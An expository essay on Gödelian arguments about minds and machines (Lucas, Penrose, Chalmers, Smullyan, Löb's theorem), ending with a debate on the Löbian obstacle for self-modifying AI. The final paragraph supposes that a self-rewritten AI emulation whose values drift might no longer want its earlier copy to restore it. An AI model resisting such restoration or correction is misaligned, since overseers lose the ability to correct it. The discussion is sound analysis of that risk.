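The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose revived the subject in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and returned to it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He also drew conclusions about physics and consciousness, which critics dispute separately, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*.

In his earlier argument, Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not find truths by a "knowably sound algorithm". The philosopher David Chalmers accepts this conclusion in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), his review of Penrose's second book, but denies that it threatens AI. He points out that we could be a sound formal system F without being able to tell that F is sound, so Penrose has to show that we could tell.

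If we are a formal system F, we could conclude that F is consistent by combining the knowledge that we are sound with the knowledge that we are F. But introspection does not reveal which formal system we are. A complete brain scan might, but then we would be using information from outside F. Learning from outside F that F is consistent involves no contradiction. An engineer can similarly add the soundness schema for T to a controller that uses T, turning it into one that uses T+1.

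Penrose proposed examining F directly. He argued that we could check that each axiom is true and each rule valid, since we would hardly rely on rules that we found dubious. Chalmers objects that F could be a simulation of an entire brain, rather than a list of axioms, that receives a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert such a program into a theory with axioms and rules, but the rules may be about as complicated as the brain, and nobody could see by inspection that they are valid.

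The 1994 book also contains a new argument. It appears in a dialogue between a human, Albert Imperator, and an advanced robot, which according to Moravec (1995), in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, summarizes about 200 pages. In Chalmers's simplified version, it runs:

1. Suppose that my reasoning powers are those of F, and that I know this.
2. I know that I am sound, so I know that F is sound. Let F′ be F with the additional axiom "I am F". This axiom is true, so I know that F′ is sound too.
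3. I therefore know that Gödel's sentence for F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove this sentence.
5. But I am now F together with the knowledge that I am F, so I can prove only what F′ proves. This contradicts line 3.

Chalmers considers this argument much better than the earlier one, because nobody has to analyse F to find out whether it is sound. It shows only that we cannot know that we are F. But that would still be a remarkable result, because it would mean we could never learn from brain science which system we are.

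Logicians have had trouble making the argument precise because it applies truth and provability to sentences that are themselves about truth and provability, which easily leads to paradox. Koellner examined the argument in a system built for this purpose in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018). Stern found in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* that no consistent theory can express it in a straightforward way. He found a reasonable theory in which Penrose's overall strategy gives a sound argument, but he considers that argument intuitively implausible.

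### A contradiction that does not need a machine

Both of Penrose's arguments use the premise "I know that I am sound". Chalmers argues that this premise alone leads to a contradiction, whether or not the mind is a machine. The idea came from discussions with Daryl McCullough, and Chalmers describes it as an adaptation of a result of Löb's.

Let B(A) mean that I believe A, and suppose that I can do ordinary arithmetic. Chalmers assumes that I can assert the following with complete certainty ("unassailably", in Penrose's sense):

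- If I can assert A, I can also assert B(A).
- If I believe A and believe A → C, I believe C.
- If I believe A, I believe that I believe A.
- I do not believe a contradiction.

The first three are the derivability conditions with belief in place of provability. The last is weaker than Penrose's premise, because it concerns only my consistency. By the same construction as in Löb's proof, there is a sentence G that is equivalent to "I do not believe G". I can then reason as follows:

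1. Suppose I believe G. Then I also believe that I believe G.
2. G is equivalent to my not believing G, so I also believe that I do not believe G. I therefore believe a contradiction.
3. But I do not believe a contradiction. So I do not believe G.
4. This is equivalent to G, so G is true.
5. I have now come to believe G, so by lines 1 and 2, I believe a contradiction.

Löb's theorem gives the same result more quickly. "I do not believe a contradiction" amounts to B(⊥) → ⊥, from which ⊥ follows in the usual logic of belief.

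These steps do not assume that a program could generate my beliefs, so the conclusion also holds for a mind that is not a machine, if that mind satisfies Chalmers's other assumptions. Lucas disagreed. He granted that a machine cannot conclude that it is consistent but claimed that "for a mind which is not a machine no such conclusion follows". Yet he accepts the assumption that people might most readily question. He writes that a conscious being that knows something also knows that it knows it, and so on for as long as anyone cares to ask.

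One could blame the contradiction on another assumption. Ahrenbach gives up the third assumption, but Montague's theorem shows that the stronger premise "whatever I know is true" leads to a contradiction even without it. Chalmers would give up the belief in one's own soundness. In his view, we may be sound, but we cannot know it unassailably, and Penrose was wrong to blame the assumption that we are machines.

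### Smullyan's believers

The logician Raymond Smullyan made these results vivid with puzzles about people who reason about their own beliefs. The puzzles in *Forever Undecided* take place on an island where knights make only true statements, knaves make only false ones, and every inhabitant is one or the other. A visiting logician believes these rules. He also believes that he is never wrong, which Smullyan calls being conceited. An inhabitant tells him, "You will never believe that I am a knight." The visitor reasons:

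1. Suppose he is a knave. Then his statement is false, so I will believe that he is a knight.
2. I am never wrong, so he really is a knight, which contradicts line 1.
3. So he is a knight.

The visitor now believes what the inhabitant said he would never believe, so the statement was false and the inhabitant is a knave. A visitor who did not think himself infallible would have stopped after line 1 and avoided the mistake.

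More modest beliefs also cause trouble. Smullyan calls a reasoner peculiar if he believes something while also believing that he does not believe it. Most people would be confident that they are not like this. Yet if a visitor with a little self-awareness believes that he will never be peculiar, the same statement by the inhabitant makes him peculiar.

Smullyan sorts reasoners by how much they know about their own beliefs. Type 4 reasoners, the most self-aware in his basic series, draw all logical consequences of their beliefs and satisfy the three derivability conditions. They also know that they are type 4, so they can work out about themselves whatever an outsider can prove about all type 4 reasoners by elementary logic. Ahrenbach quotes Smullyan's remark that there is "a complete parallelism" between such reasoners and mathematical systems that prove theorems.

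Löb's theorem also fits on the island. Suppose that the engineer is of type 4, believes the island's rules, and trusts her own judgement: "If I come to believe that the valve plan is safe, then it is safe." An inhabitant tells her, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, then the plan is safe." She can reason:

1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he told me. I will also believe that I believe he is a knight, so I will believe that the plan is safe.
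2. If I believe that the plan is safe, then it is safe. (This is her trust in herself.)
3. So if I come to believe that he is a knight, the plan is safe. This is what he told me, so he is a knight.
4. I now believe that he is a knight, so the plan is safe.

She has accepted the plan without looking at it. A knave could have said the same about a disastrous plan, and her believing him would have made his statement false. Without line 2, she could conclude only that if she comes to believe him, she will believe the plan is safe.

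A visitor can avoid this by refusing to believe the rules of the island, as Smullyan recommends to anyone who meets such an inhabitant. A theory like PA cannot avoid it this way, because it proves that L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ".

Smullyan also describes a safer kind of self-trust, which *Forever Undecided* calls stability. A stable reasoner believes p whenever he believes that he believes p. If the engineer is stable and becomes convinced that Monday's thinking will lead her to accept the plan, she accepts it now. She does not need a general belief that her judgements are true. Any sound theory is stable in the corresponding sense, although it cannot prove its own soundness schema.

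### Whether human belief meets the conditions

The real engineer believes "if I conclude on Monday that the plan is safe, then it is safe", but she does not yet believe that the plan is safe. If she met all the conditions of Löb's theorem, holding the first belief would lead her to believe that the plan is safe. So either she fails to meet one of the conditions, or her trust in herself is weaker than it sounds.

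The engineer does not believe every consequence of her beliefs. Smullyan admits that even his simplest reasoners need "something like immortality", since there are infinitely many logical truths to believe. Koellner adds that most logical truths have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. But the argument about the inhabitant and the plan has only four lines, and she can follow it, so it still applies to her even if she does not believe enormously long sentences. Similarly, Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem applies to machines with limits on the length of their proofs.

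When people hear such an argument, they suspect a trick, refuse the conclusion, and go on using the same kind of reasoning elsewhere. This is sensible, but it resembles what Lucas called irrational in a machine, which is rejecting a proof because of where it leads. An engineer could build a machine that behaves this way, but it would be harder to prove that it refuses the right conclusions.

The engineer also cannot write down a theory that contains her reasoning. To license a successor, A1 has to prove something about a specific theory, but nobody knows the axioms behind the engineer's reasoning on Monday. People also change their assumptions. A mathematician who is convinced that PA is sound can adopt its soundness as a new axiom, as Weaver's rational actor does. Chalmers suggests that if she keeps extending her theory in this way, she will reach a step that is too complex for her. Near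 that limit, she might use a method soundly without being able to see that it is valid.

Changes of assumption can also go wrong. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that adopts unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas objected that it might adopt the negation of a Gödel sentence. Its theory would then be consistent but false, like W, so it would never find a contradiction that made it drop the statement. He also claimed that Gödel's method still applies to such a machine, because rules for adopting and dropping axioms are still rules. That does not follow, because Gödel's theorem concerns theories whose theorems a program can list, and in general no program can list the statements that such a machine will keep forever.

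*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post about agents that are part of the world they reason about, generalizes the complaint. It argues that formal rules for manipulating symbols are by themselves a poor model of how such agents reason, and that a better model removes the basis of the difficulty. Such rules may well be a poor model of people. But Chalmers's derivation doesn't involve a formal theory, so the engineer can't become certain of her own consistency just because she doesn't reason within one.

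The most important difference is probably that human trust comes in degrees. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she will approve the plan on Monday, and that 98 percent of the plans she approves this way are safe. If she rejects the plan, the valve stays shut and nothing happens. The risk of leaving the decision until Monday is then 0.5 × 0.02, or 1 percent. She can accept this risk without proving anything about her reasoning on Monday or already believing that the plan is safe.

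Having degrees of belief would not be enough for a person to avoid the limit if she always knew exactly how sure she was. The problem would still arise with a sentence such as "If I am at least 95 percent sure of this sentence, then the plan is safe."

1. Suppose she is less than 95 percent sure of it and knows this. Then she knows that its first half is false, which makes the whole sentence true, so she is certain of it. This is a contradiction.
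2. So she is at least 95 percent sure of it. If she knows this too, she must be at least 95 percent sure that the plan is safe.
3. The same argument with "unsafe" in place of "safe" makes her at least 95 percent sure that the plan is unsafe. She cannot coherently be that sure of both.

Real people rarely know whether they are 94 or 96 percent sure of something, so the first line fails for them. They can therefore be confident in their own judgement partly because that confidence is approximate and they know only roughly how strong it is.

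### A billion changes to oneself

In a footnote to their 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider the objection that people manage without solving the Löbian obstacle. They answer that a limit on all computable minds would also apply to people. If people have a way around it, an AI should be able to use it too. Lucas and Penrose would deny that human minds are computable, but Chalmers's argument suggests that being noncomputable would not help a mind be certain about itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff don't settle in the footnote how people do it or whether their way is reliable enough for a machine that rewrites itself.

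Participants in an online discussion of MIRI's research disagreed about whether people face this limit. A machine-learning researcher wrote that people seem perfectly able to predict their own future behaviour, and that he had not seen an argument why AIs should be different. He thought human reasoning was so unlike anything Gödel or Löb had described that their theorems were a strange place to start. Another participant asked why an AI could not simply extrapolate from experience, as people do.

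One reply was that human success shows that the problem has a solution but does not explain what the solution is. People reason that their decisions will be good because their beliefs correspond to reality, but no formal framework yet captures this reasoning.

A second defender of the research agreed that ordinary human reasoning should not run into the obstacle, but doubted that such reasoning is reliable enough. People often misjudge how they will act when only their mood has changed. He asked the critic to imagine a computer emulation of his own brain that tries to become far more intelligent while keeping its values, through billions of mostly small changes. If the emulation relied on careful human judgement, he argued, it would either break, end up with different values, or realize how much confidence each change requires and give up. Formally verified proofs were the only way he knew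 to reach that confidence for most of the changes.

For a 90 percent chance of getting through a billion independent changes without a disaster, the risk of each change must be about one in ten billion. The engineer's 1 percent risk is about a hundred million times as large.

The critic did not think the emulation captured their disagreement. He wanted a concrete case in which the obstacle gets in the way, and his own work on verifying programs suggested that an AI could avoid it by choosing changes that are easy to check. For example, the AI could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and record which groups can lead to which. A finite calculation would then show whether a change is safe. More generally, the AI could require a proof of safety with every change.

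His opponent answered that work on the Löbian obstacle starts from this requirement. The critic trusts an AI that follows it because he believes that a change with a proof of safety is safe. The AI has to make the same inference when it builds a successor that will approve changes in this way. It cannot examine the millionth successor in detail, because a much more intelligent agent will design that one. The opponent conceded that he could not describe a real AI that faces the obstacle, because nobody could yet describe a real AI of this kind.

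The estimate of one in ten billion assumes that every bad change is final. An emulation could tolerate a much higher rate of mistakes if it kept a copy of its earlier self, which could test the new version and be restored if something went wrong. This would work better for a change that made it worse at arithmetic than for a gradual change in its values, because the new version might no longer want to restore the old one, and the old one might not understand the new version well enough to notice the change.
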